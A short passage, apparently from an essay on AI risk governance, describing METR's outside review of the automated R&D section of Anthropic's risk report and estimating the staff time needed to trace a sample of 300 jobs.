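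An outside review can also change how readers interpret a company's own report. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

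Checking the split seems manageable. If tracing a job takes two hours, a sample of 300 takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of staff time. The same amount would cover tracing the sample and leave about 12 weeks for the other four checks.
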